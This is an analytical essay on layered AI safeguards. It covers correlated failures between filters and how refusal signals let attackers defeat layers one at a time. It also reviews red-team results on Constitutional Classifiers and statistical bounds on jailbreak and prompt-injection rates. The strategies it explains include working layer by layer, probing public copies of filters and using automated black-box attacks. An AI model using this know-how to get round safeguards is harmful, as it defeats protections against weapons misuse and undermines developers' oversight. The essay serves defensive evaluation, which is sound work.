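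In the longer search, five of the six other layers left the success rate within the margin of error for the undefended model (69% to 79%). Only the aggregator made a measurable difference.

### Attacking a model with no defence twice

For the 15 pairs of layers that don't include the guard model, phi calculated from the behaviour overlap was between 0.49 and 0.65. The first version of the study found values between 0.30 and 0.75 and concluded that the layers tend to fail together. On its face, this finding is serious because the layers work in quite different ways.

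As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the longer search three times against Vicuna with no safeguards. Phi between these runs averaged 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of layers were above that, the highest by 0.026, while the three control values differed by up to 0.094. The layers' failures were therefore no more strongly correlated than the bare model's failures across repeated attacks. This gives no reason to think that particular pairs of safeguards share a weakness, but the layers aren't independent, since a phi of about 0.6 is far from zero.

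The control also shows that multiplying can lower the estimated failure rate even when the layers have no effect. Each run against the bare model succeeded on about 74% of behaviours. Treating the two runs as tests of two safeguards and multiplying their success rates would give 55%. With a phi of 0.62, the two-layer formula gives 67% for the share of behaviours on which both runs succeed.

The runs agree because some behaviours are much easier to get out of the model than others. Eckhardt and Lee described the same pattern for software, with program inputs in place of harmful behaviours. In a statistical model fitted to all the attempts, the behaviour the attacker was pursuing accounted for 69% of the variation in success. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared only behaviours on which the undefended model had done equally badly, the average phi for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop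 of 71%. A second method, which estimates how large phi would be if the layers had only difficulty in common, attributes 83% of phi to difficulty.

These shares depend on the model and the attack. On Llama-2, which gave a harmful answer on only about 15% of attempts when undefended, difficulty explained 34% of the average phi. On Vicuna with the shorter search, it explained 48%. The conclusion about the pairs was the same with the shorter search, where only one pair had a phi above its control value, and only by 0.03.

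One control run is not enough, though. On Llama-2, comparing the first two runs gave a phi of 0.504, and no pair of layers exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run added two values, 0.237 and 0.171, and eight pairs then exceeded the average of the three values. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore draw no conclusion about pairs of layers on Llama-2, where the attack succeeds so rarely that a few behaviours can change phi substantially.

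### The same prompt in front of every layer

A deployed stack handles one prompt at a time, so the prompt overlap is closer to what a developer needs. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches on Vicuna, one against each layer and one against the bare model, and ran all 800 prompts through every layer.

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts and passed on the model's own answers, so they had a phi of 1.00 with each other and with the undefended model. The anomaly filter blocked seven prompts and the middle probe 30, and both gave nearly the same results as no defence. The guard model blocked 786.

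Without results for the undefended model, a tester might have concluded that the two layers share a blind spot and looked for its cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always running the undefended model on the same prompts. For the 18 pairs in which at most one layer changes how the model writes its answer, the smaller of the two layers' phi values with the undefended model predicted the pair's phi to within 0.04. The pairwise figures mostly measured how much each layer did and hardly measured how the two worked together.

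Prompts optimised against one layer also worked on the others. With the guard model excluded, a prompt succeeded 71.7% of the time against the layer it had been optimised for and 69.5% of the time against the rest. The similar rates may mean that most of these layers gave the attacker nothing to adapt to, which is a simpler explanation than attacks transferring well between defences.

A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection, so ranking layers by block rate can put them in the wrong order. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but still had a phi of 0.965 with the undefended model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its phi was 0.52, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

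These prompt results come from one of the three replicates, so it's not known how much they would vary from run to run.

### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three figures for the assembled stack: the success rate of an attack on the whole stack, the share of behaviours on which separate attacks on every layer succeeded (the intersection), and the success rate against the best single layer. They also attacked the other six layers without the guard model, because all three figures are close to zero when it is included.

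| Stack on Vicuna | Attacked as a whole | Intersection of separate attacks | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

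Six layers together cut the attack success rate by 7.4 percentage points compared with the best single layer, less than half the 17.4-point cut predicted from the intersection. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. Adding the weaker layer would have used more computing time, and perhaps caused more refusals of harmless requests, without any measurable gain in protection.

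The real result exceeded the intersection in all three replicates, both for the six-layer stack and for each pair, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The pattern was the same on Llama-2, where the attack on six layers succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% predicted from the intersection and 5.3% for the best single layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed explain the gap by interactions between layers, which can't show up when each layer is measured alone. Random variation between attack searches would also produce a gap. Two attacks on the bare model both succeed on about 67% of behaviours, seven points less than a single attack, compared with gaps of seven to nine points for the four pairs. Under the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues assume for repeated attacks, six searches against the bare model would all succeed on only about 56% of behaviours, 18 points below the true 74%. Much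 of the gap may therefore come from the estimation method rather than the layers. Either way, the developer's prediction is too optimistic.

Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates from the longer search gives about 14%, a quarter of the measured 57.3%. This comparison exaggerates the error that comes from assuming independence. Vicuna gave no harmful answer on 26% of attempts even without safeguards, and the multiplication counts that resistance six times. Counting it once, and including only each layer's change to the 74%, gives about 64%, slightly above the measured rate. The 14% is still a realistic mistake, because published evaluations often report a single rate for a model and a defence together.

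In the first version of the study, the intersection erred in the opposite direction, giving a predicted attack success rate of 19% of behaviours against the six layers. When Alotaibi and colleagues attacked the stack directly, they found no prompt that passed all six layers on any of the 100 behaviours. They concluded that the intersection overstates the danger, because a prompt that gets past one layer is often stopped by another.

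Several things changed between the versions. The first set each threshold on the same 100 harmless prompts it later used to measure refusals, so blocking 1% meant blocking a single prompt. The anomaly filter looked like the strongest of the six layers, with attacks succeeding 35% of the time. When Alotaibi and colleagues reset the thresholds on 805 outside instructions, that rose to 64%. The later experiment used outside instructions from the start, and the filter blocked almost nothing on Vicuna. The first version also ran each search only once. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that an earlier version of their work had a fault in its random numbers, which made searches against different layers repeat each other whenever the layers had no effect. It is not clear which change mattered most, but a developer who read only one of the two versions would have learned the wrong rule about which way the intersection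 errs.

### Refusing harmless requests

Each layer can also refuse harmless requests, and under a veto rule those refusals add up. On 100 harmless prompts matched to the harmful behaviours, Vicuna alone refused 8%. With a single layer added, the rate ranged from 8% for each of the two text filters to 39% for the priming prompt, with the guard model at 26%.

Sixty percent of the prompts were refused by at least one of these seven arrangements, so a developer would expect the assembled stack to refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including every prompt that any layer had refused on its own and 23 that none had. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model writes, so the layers after them judge a different answer. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the refusal rate predicted from the separate results was 90%, and the stack's was 99.5%.

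If the layers' refusals were independent, the seven rates would combine to 81%, close to the measured 83%. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because this calculation counts the model's own 8% refusal rate seven times. Counting it once gives about 68%, well below the measured rate.

Against the longer search, the seven-layer stack's protection does not justify its extra refusals. Attacks succeeded on seven of 300 attempts against the stack and nine of 300 against the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. But the stack would refuse 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard model alone. That would make it unusable for a general chatbot, though a service that handles only a narrow set of requests might tolerate more refusals.

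The comparison does not work for Llama-2, because the undefended model already refused half of the matched harmless prompts and the full stack refused all of them.

### Noisy grades and weak layers

The grader itself introduced error. When it judged identical text twice, it changed its verdict on whether an answer was harmful 4.7% of the time. It also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, most of which another grader then judged harmful. Counting those answers as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rates by seven to nine percentage points for most layers.

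One of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the grades, most of them chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or had declined to grade them. The researcher labelled 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated grades. On the 80 answers where the grader had been consistent, the two agreed 79% of the time. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could easily change the ranking of the five layers that had almost no effect. Replacing the grader's labels with the researcher's raised success rates by up to six percentage points per layer, and no pair of layers without the guard model had a phi above the control.

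A larger difficulty is that the method only works on weak layers. Phi can't be calculated if a layer never fails, and means little if it fails only a handful of times. On Vicuna, the guard model's phi with the other layers was between 0.01 and 0.11, but mostly because the guard rarely let anything through, so these low values are weak evidence of independence. On Llama-2, the attack on the full stack failed all 300 times, and the intersection predicted one success. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as finding no successful attack within the search budget, not as a success rate of zero, and they leave open how to measure overlap between safeguards that work well.

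Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and all the attacks were single prompts. Each search followed one fixed strategy, whereas a real attacker could switch between strategies, which matters given the guard model's 3% and 19%. The layers also ran in one fixed order, and the results may not hold for another. A company's stack may well have several layers that each stop a good share of attacks. This experiment had only one such layer, so its 57.3% and 2.3% can't be used to predict how that stack would perform.

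## What a refusal reveals and how it changes the attacker's cost

Developers can reply that safeguards don't have to make misuse impossible. Most people will give up if getting a harmful answer takes more work than the answer is worth, and independent layers might multiply that work, though they can't rule out success. How much work the layers add depends largely on what an attacker learns from each refusal.

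### Effort in place of time

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probabilities can describe attacks, though many security specialists distrust them because attacks are deliberate. People once made a similar objection about software, since a faulty program fails every time it receives the same input under the same conditions. Both objections concern how a failure comes about, but a system's owner wants to know when the next one will happen. The owner doesn't know what attackers will try and the attackers don't know what will work, so probabilities can express the uncertainty of both as degrees of belief.

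Littlewood and Strigini admit that the numbers are hard to get. Vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, but a single attack by a hostile government produces almost none. They think rough estimates still help in comparing designs, and that writing the estimates down lets other people question an expert's assumptions. They also separate the first intrusion through a hole from later ones, because attackers may exploit the hole intensively until someone fixes it. The effort needed for a first success is therefore a poor guide to the total harm, as the reuse of one wording against the three filters showed.

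Engineers usually measure reliability by the time until a machine fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, argued that time is rarely a good measure of security against deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, skill, practice on a different system, and bribes, which take no time but work better the larger they are. The owner would then estimate the mean effort to the next breach, or the chance that the system resists an attack of a given effort.

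Littlewood and colleagues tentatively suggested that attackers who try their best ideas first become less likely to succeed as they go on, while those who learn from failure become more likely to. They didn't know which tendency was stronger and wanted experiments to find out.

### Two keys instead of one

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measured an attacker's effort in tries. They modelled a motor controller that sends each message over three encrypted cables and accepts whatever two of the three agree on. A saboteur therefore needs the keys to two cables to forge a command. They assumed that a flaw had left few enough possible keys to search, and compared using one shared key with using a separate key for each cable.

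Suppose there are 1,000 possible keys and the attacker can make 200 tries. With a shared key, the chance of success is 20%. With separate keys, the attacker's best strategy is to work on one cable until its key turns up and then start on another, because each failed guess rules out a key for that cable and improves the odds of the next guess. For t tries and T possible keys, the chance of finding two keys is about t²/(2T²), or 2% here. Dividing the tries equally among the cables would lower the chance to about 1.3%.

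The attacker would need about 632 tries to get back to a 20% chance of success, roughly three times as many as with a shared key. Separate keys raise the number of tries tenfold, from 20 to 200, for an attacker willing to accept a 2% chance, but only double it, from 1,000 to 2,000, for one who wants to be certain. The average number of tries also only doubles. Gashi and colleagues conclude that separate keys add a lot to encryption that is already fairly strong and very little to weak encryption.

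The attacker can tell when a key is right because the checksum in the decrypted message comes out correct, so the tries for the two keys add instead of multiplying. Without a sign like this, the attacker would have to guess both keys together, from a million possible pairs.

Littlewood and Strigini describe another way the extra effort can disappear. If each of N servers has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all of them takes about N times the effort of breaking into one. But if every server runs software with the same defect, an attacker who finds it can enter them all with hardly any extra work.

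### The product and the sum

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gives the extreme example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly has to test about fifty billion billion of them on average. If a defect makes each dial click at the correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total.

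A stack of safeguards works similarly. Let p_i be the chance that a newly drawn wording gets past layer i, and suppose that the n layers are independent. If the attacker learns only that the stack as a whole refused, every try has to get past all the layers at once:

expected tries = (1/p1) × (1/p2) × … × (1/pn)

If the attacker learns which layer refused, and can adjust the request for each layer separately, the tries add up instead:

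expected tries = 1/p1 + 1/p2 + … + 1/pn

For three layers that each let through 10% of wordings, the attacker needs 1,000 tries in the first case and 30 in the second. For six such layers, the figures are a million and 60. The second-case figures are slightly too high, because the try that first gets past one layer also tests the next. Subtracting one try for each layer after the first gives 28 tries for three layers.

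In the three-filter example, an attacker who knows that filter A blocked a request changes only the first digit until it is a 7. The attacker then keeps the 7 and changes the second digit until filter B lets the request through, then does the same for the third filter. If all refusals are identical, the attacker can't tell that the first digit is already right and will probably change it on the next try.

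Extra layers still help when refusals show which layer blocked the attempt, especially against an attacker who would settle for a small chance of success. Against a single layer, the attacker has a 10% chance of success in one try. Against three layers, a 10% chance takes about a dozen tries if refusals identify the layer and about 105 if they don't.

### Where real systems fall between the two

The sum assumes that a change made to get past one layer doesn't undo the attacker's success against another. This holds for digits, but in a real stack one text may have to pass several layers, and rewording it for one may trigger another. Suppose a change made for a later layer preserves each earlier pass with probability s, and the attacker goes back to the last version that passed the earlier layers whenever a pass is lost. The first layer still takes ten tries, but the second takes 10/s and the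 third 10/s².

| Chance that a change leaves an earlier pass intact | Average tries for three layers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 50% | 70 |
| 20% | 310 |
| 10% | 1,110 |

In the last row, a changed wording is no more likely to pass the earlier layers than a completely new one, so knowing which layer refused doesn't help. A blind search is slightly quicker, averaging 1,000 tries. At 50%, however, the attacker still needs fewer than a tenth as many tries as a blind search, so the attacker keeps most of the advantage despite some interference between layers.

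The product can also be too high, because it assumes that the layers are independent. In Yang's test, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, an attacker drawing actions at random would need about 90 tries to get one past both. Yang measured a joint miss rate of 5.2%, which reduces this to about 19 tries. The sum of the tries needed to pass each judge separately is also about 19, so the overlap between these judges helps a blind attacker about as much as refusals that name the layer would help against independent ones.

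McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, classify stacks by what an attacker can observe:

- In a *separable* stack, the attacker can send text to each component alone, for example because the company also offers its filter as a separate service.
- In a *semi-separable* stack, the attacker can use only the whole system but sees which component blocked a request.
- In an *inseparable* stack, the attacker sees only that something blocked it.

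The product describes an ideal inseparable stack, and the sum describes an ideal semi-separable one. A separable stack can be worse for the developer than either, because an attacker who tests every wording on all three layers can make progress on each in parallel and needs only about 18 wordings on average. If the attacker tests wordings on a public copy of a filter, the company running the stack may not see the failed tries.

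McKenzie and colleagues built an open filter pipeline that stopped every request in a fixed attack test, but 71% got through when the attack was designed to defeat it. They also report that responses from Claude Opus 4 revealed which component had blocked a request, and that GPT-5 users could infer this from indirect signs over several requests. Both models date from 2025, and their developers may have changed this behavior since.

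### Making refusals look the same

The simplest countermeasure is to give every refusal the same form. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that when a filter blocks a request, the main model could write the refusal, so that it reads like the model's own. They also suggest running every request through all the stages, even if the first one blocks it, because a quick refusal may reveal that an early layer was responsible. This second measure uses extra computing time, since the model has to write answers that nobody will see.

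*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many refusals a filter is really responsible for. The filter in the study replaces the model's answer with a fixed text. The tester knows this text and can separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals exactly. An attacker doesn't know it, and the study calls recovering the distinction from outside "a research problem in its own right". But an attacker who sees enough refusals can use the repeated text as a clue.

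Some systems hide the refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that when safety classifiers flag a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the request goes to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the agent that sent it notices nothing unusual. The attacker learns less than from a refusal but still gets an answer, so the protection depends on which requests the second model refuses and how capable it is.

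Uninformative refusals also make things harder for honest users. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a bare refusal can't tell whether to rephrase the question, explain the reason for it or give up. *FORK* (2026), which develops safeguards against attackers who read every refusal, instructs the guardrail to limit what it discloses while letting users recover safely after a rejection. The instructions also state that "rejecting broadly is not a successful defense".

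Even perfectly uniform refusals would not stop an attacker who practises on other systems. In another test by McKenzie and colleagues, 33% of requests got through their pipeline although the attackers had prepared without access to it. That is less than half of the 71%, but the attacks also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much uniform refusals would help. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also advise companies not to release their filters or closely related ones, and to train filters on private data so that they differ from the ones attackers can access.

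### Layers that read the whole exchange

A layer that reads both the request and the answer can recognise a harmful answer that looks harmless on its own. It also makes it harder for an attacker to work on one layer at a time, because any change to the request or the answer might change that layer's verdict. In the table above, this corresponds to a lower chance that an earlier pass survives.

A layer that reads the whole exchange also reads the attacker's own words. McKenzie and colleagues left such a layer out of their pipeline because a text that gets past the input filter might get past this layer as well. Reading the whole exchange may therefore make the layers harder to attack separately but more likely to fail together, and a developer has to test which effect is larger.

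What a layer reads can matter more than how well it classifies. *0%, 45%, or 99%* also ran one filter on the same attacks in different forms. The filter blocked nothing when an image carried the harmful content and the filter received only a placeholder. It blocked 28 to 30 prompts in each of three settings when it read the encoded text as the attacker had sent it, and 98 when the testers gave it the plain request behind the attack. A deployed filter wouldn't have that plain request, though a layer that also reads the model's answer might be able to infer it.

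Littlewood and Strigini describe a more deliberate way to choose layers, called tailored diversity, in which each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For a stack whose input filter can't read encoded text, this would mean adding a layer that checks the model's output, even if another input filter has a lower miss rate on its own.

### Limiting the number of tries

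Developers can also limit how many times someone may fail. Suppose a company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, three independent layers each let through 10% of wordings, and rewording a request to pass one layer never affects whether it passes another.

| | Refusals look the same | Refusals identify the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average tries | 1,000 | 30 |
| Average accounts | About 50 | About 2 |
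| Chance of success with one account | 2% | About a third |
| Chance of success with two accounts | 4% | About 80% |

The two measures work much better together than separately. Without a limit on attempts, a program could send 1,000 requests quickly, so uniform refusals alone would delay the attacker only briefly. With the limit alone, the attacker would need only a second account. With both, the attacker needs about 50 accounts. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a different payment card, but a minor one if each requires only an email address.

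A stricter limit forces the attacker to use more accounts. If the company closed accounts after three blocked requests, the attacker would need about 333 accounts on average with uniform refusals and ten without. But the limit also applies to harmless users. If the stack blocked 1% of a user's harmless requests, that user would reach 20 blocks after 2,000 requests on average and three after 300. Users who work on sensitive subjects could reach the limit much sooner. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, Vicuna with the guard model refused 26% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. At that rate, a user would reach 20 refusals after about 77 requests and three after about 12. A company could count only the clearest violations towards a ban, or slow an account down before closing it.

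Limits on accounts also raise the question, left open by Littlewood and colleagues in 1993, of whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large attack. In the simplest model, where attackers succeed at random, only total effort matters, but they doubted that this was realistic. For the three layers, the answer depends on what refusals reveal. With uniform refusals, 30 tries have about a 3% chance of success whether one person makes all of them or 30 people make one each. If refusals identify the layer, one person with 30 tries succeeds about 60% of the time, while 30 people who each try once without communicating still have only a 3% chance between them.

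People who share what they learn can do as well as the single attacker. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone guessing passwords from a finite list, who could sell the failed guesses to another attacker because they shorten the remaining search. If the company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can continue from the same point with a new one. Account limits therefore work best against people who try a few times and leave, and worst against organised groups.

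### Many weak layers against a capable attacker

The argument that more layers mean more work for an attacker has a serious weakness, because the pass rates depend on who is attacking. Suppose ten layers each let through 90% of an expert's tries. Even if refusals reveal nothing, the expert needs fewer than three tries on average, while a single layer that lets through 10% would take ten. If the same ten layers each let through only 10% of a beginner's tries, the beginner would need ten billion. A developer who measured the stack with beginners would not learn how little it slows down an expert.

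Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support this. The six layers other than the guard model reduced the success rate of the longer attack search on Vicuna from 74% to 57%. Averaged over all the harmful behaviours, the attacker needed about 1.7 of these searches per success instead of 1.4. With the guard model alone, the attacker needed about 33, although the shorter search got past the guard model far more often than the longer one did.

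Even a weak layer may help by exposing the attacker or slowing them down. Littlewood and colleagues count detection as a loss to the attacker, and Gashi and colleagues point out that greater effort may persuade attackers to choose another target. Suppose that each blocked request has a 1% chance of leading someone at the company to identify and stop the attacker. Someone who searches three 10% layers blindly then succeeds before being caught 9% of the time. If refusals identify the layer, this rises to about 75%. The expert facing ten weak layers succeeds 98% of the time.

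Detection therefore protects best against attackers who need many tries, while an expert who needs only a few is likely to succeed before anyone notices. A higher chance of detection helps against all three. If reviewers caught the sender of half of all blocked requests, the expert would succeed only about half the time, the attacker who learns which layer refused about 0.6% of the time, and the blind attacker about 0.2%. To catch senders, a company must examine blocked requests and recognise the same person behind a new account.

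Delay is useful if the developer uses the time. If the developer allowed 20 blocked requests per day instead of closing the account, a blind search from one account would take 50 days on average, and one guided by refusals would take two. During those 50 days the developer could retrain a filter or add a rule for the attacks that came closest. An attacker working layer by layer needs only about ten more tries to get past a changed filter. The change may hinder others far more, since a wording that has already spread might stop working for everyone who copied it.

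## What can be claimed for a stack of deployed safeguards

Developers who don't multiply miss rates still have to tell customers, regulators and their own managers how well a stack works. Since 2025 they and outside testers have mostly reported the joint miss rate on stated traffic, the share of targets on which a stated attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts, or the effort a stated red team spent and what it found. A *red team* is a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A developer can sometimes also guarantee that a stack blocks every input in a stated set.

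Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish another. For example, a red team's failure to break a stack of safeguards doesn't guarantee that it is secure, as the history of one of Anthropic's stacks shows.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a stack that puts an input filter and an output filter around one of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model writes training examples for the filters from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The output filter checks an answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway.

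The filters are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because an untrained person trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part over two months. The participants knew the stack's design and could earn up to $15,000 by getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that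 a model without safeguards gave.

One report at first seemed to show that the output filter had failed. The filter had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) reach the participant after the flag. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this fault.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could hardly have offered it to customers. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a stack built with the same technique. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the project, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in one week trying to get answers to eight questions. Four participants got all eight answered, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal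 jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the demo was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and the company left the filters unchanged all week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the two-filter design and three successors. It classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

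| Stack | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter and output filter | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's activations, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

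Four of the 13 jailbreaks in the first row worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported needing 27 hours on average. This is consistent with the earlier prototype's 4,720 hours without a success, because that prototype refused far more harmless requests. A reader who remembered only "thousands of hours" would have badly misjudged the version that customers could use.

Participants found no jailbreak that got the stack in the third row to answer all the questions about as well as an unguarded model would. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for this stack, with substantial effort and automated tools.

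The last row looks best but is based on a single find. At the first row's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The improvement is plausible, but the counts are too small to show how large it is.

Nearly everyone in the public demo failed to beat Constitutional Classifiers, but an automated attack from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later succeeded. UK AISI believes it is the first automated attack to do so. The attacker sees only whether the stack blocks each input, so making all refusals identical doesn't prevent the attack. According to UK AISI, defences that look at one interaction at a time have difficulty stopping it.

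### Misses on stated traffic

A developer can claim that, of the harmful requests from a stated source, at most a certain share gets past the whole stack. To support this, a tester draws n harmful requests independently from that source, runs each one through the assembled stack and checks the answers. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

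(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 300 requests, the joint miss rate is at most about 1%. One miss in n requests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The calculation requires independent samples but not independent layers, because the tester counts the requests that get past every layer.

A perfect score often proves little about the failure rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injections, instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads, failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 of the company's browser test scenarios. The bound is 3/129, or 2.3%, so the result is compatible with attackers hijacking the agent in one of every 43 such scenarios.

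Willison (2026) discusses a test in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If those were independent samples, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. Willison still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The bound covers only attempts from the same source as the 6,000, so it doesn't limit how often such an attacker would succeed.

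The result can depend heavily on the source of the attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the nonprofit ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks. Each percentage is correct for its own source of attacks, but neither predicts what the next attacker will achieve.

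Misses are also hard to measure on real traffic because developers don't know which requests are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05% refusal rate on a month of traffic, but that doesn't show how often the stack misses harmful requests. To measure that, someone would have to check a random sample of the requests that got through. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 300 harmful ones means examining about three million.

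The person or model grading the answers also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's public demo, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one of the questions. If a grader recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Near-duplicate requests also weaken the claim. If a request's topic determines whether it gets through, 1,000 rewordings of ten requests provide little more evidence than ten samples.

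A sample can also contain no misses even when some wordings would get through, and an attacker could reuse those wordings. With the three filters, a tester who drew 1,000 wordings at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no misses.

### Success within a stated number of attempts

A developer can specify an attacker, a number of attempts k and a set of targets, then report the share of targets on which the attacker succeeded at least once. Several developers now publish such figures in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model.

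Developers have to measure these rates at each k, because they can't reliably calculate them from the success rate of one attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one, ten and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after one and 15 attempts. The last column below shows the rates predicted by compounding the one-attempt rate.

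| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Compounding overstates the success rate here, probably because some targets are much harder than others, as Feng and colleagues found for repeated jailbreak attempts. But it could understate the rate for an attacker who learns from each failure. Measured rates can be compared fairly at the same number of attempts. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company.

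Attack success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without those safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A claim that the model "resists prompt injection" could therefore be based on the coding result even though a customer uses the model to operate a graphical interface.

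Readers also need to know whether a percentage counts attempts or targets. In May 2026, VentureBeat compared both kinds of figure for Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser. Safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model could reason before acting. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and six succeed. The success rate is 0.5% of attempts, but the attacker may have succeeded in anywhere from one scenario (0.8%) to six (4.7%).

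A claim about known attacks is weaker still. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only through known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and other services. Such a test can confirm that those attacks still fail, but attackers can write new ones. OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol partly on jailbreaks from earlier tests, but it also ran new automated attacks and used outside testers. The claim compares two models, so it gives no attack success rate for either.

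### Effort spent by a stated red team

A red-team claim should include who did the testing, what access they had, how much they were paid, how long they spent and everything they found. UK AISI has the longest published record of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, and AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested.

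The time needed to break the safeguards varied greatly. Two leading systems, released six months apart, had safeguards against requests about biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new method for the second. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also found that the strength of a company's safeguards depends mostly on the effort the company puts into them, and hardly at all on how capable its model is.

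The same model can also resist jailbreaks well on one subject and poorly on another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer who reports only the five hours overstates how well the whole stack resists jailbreaks.

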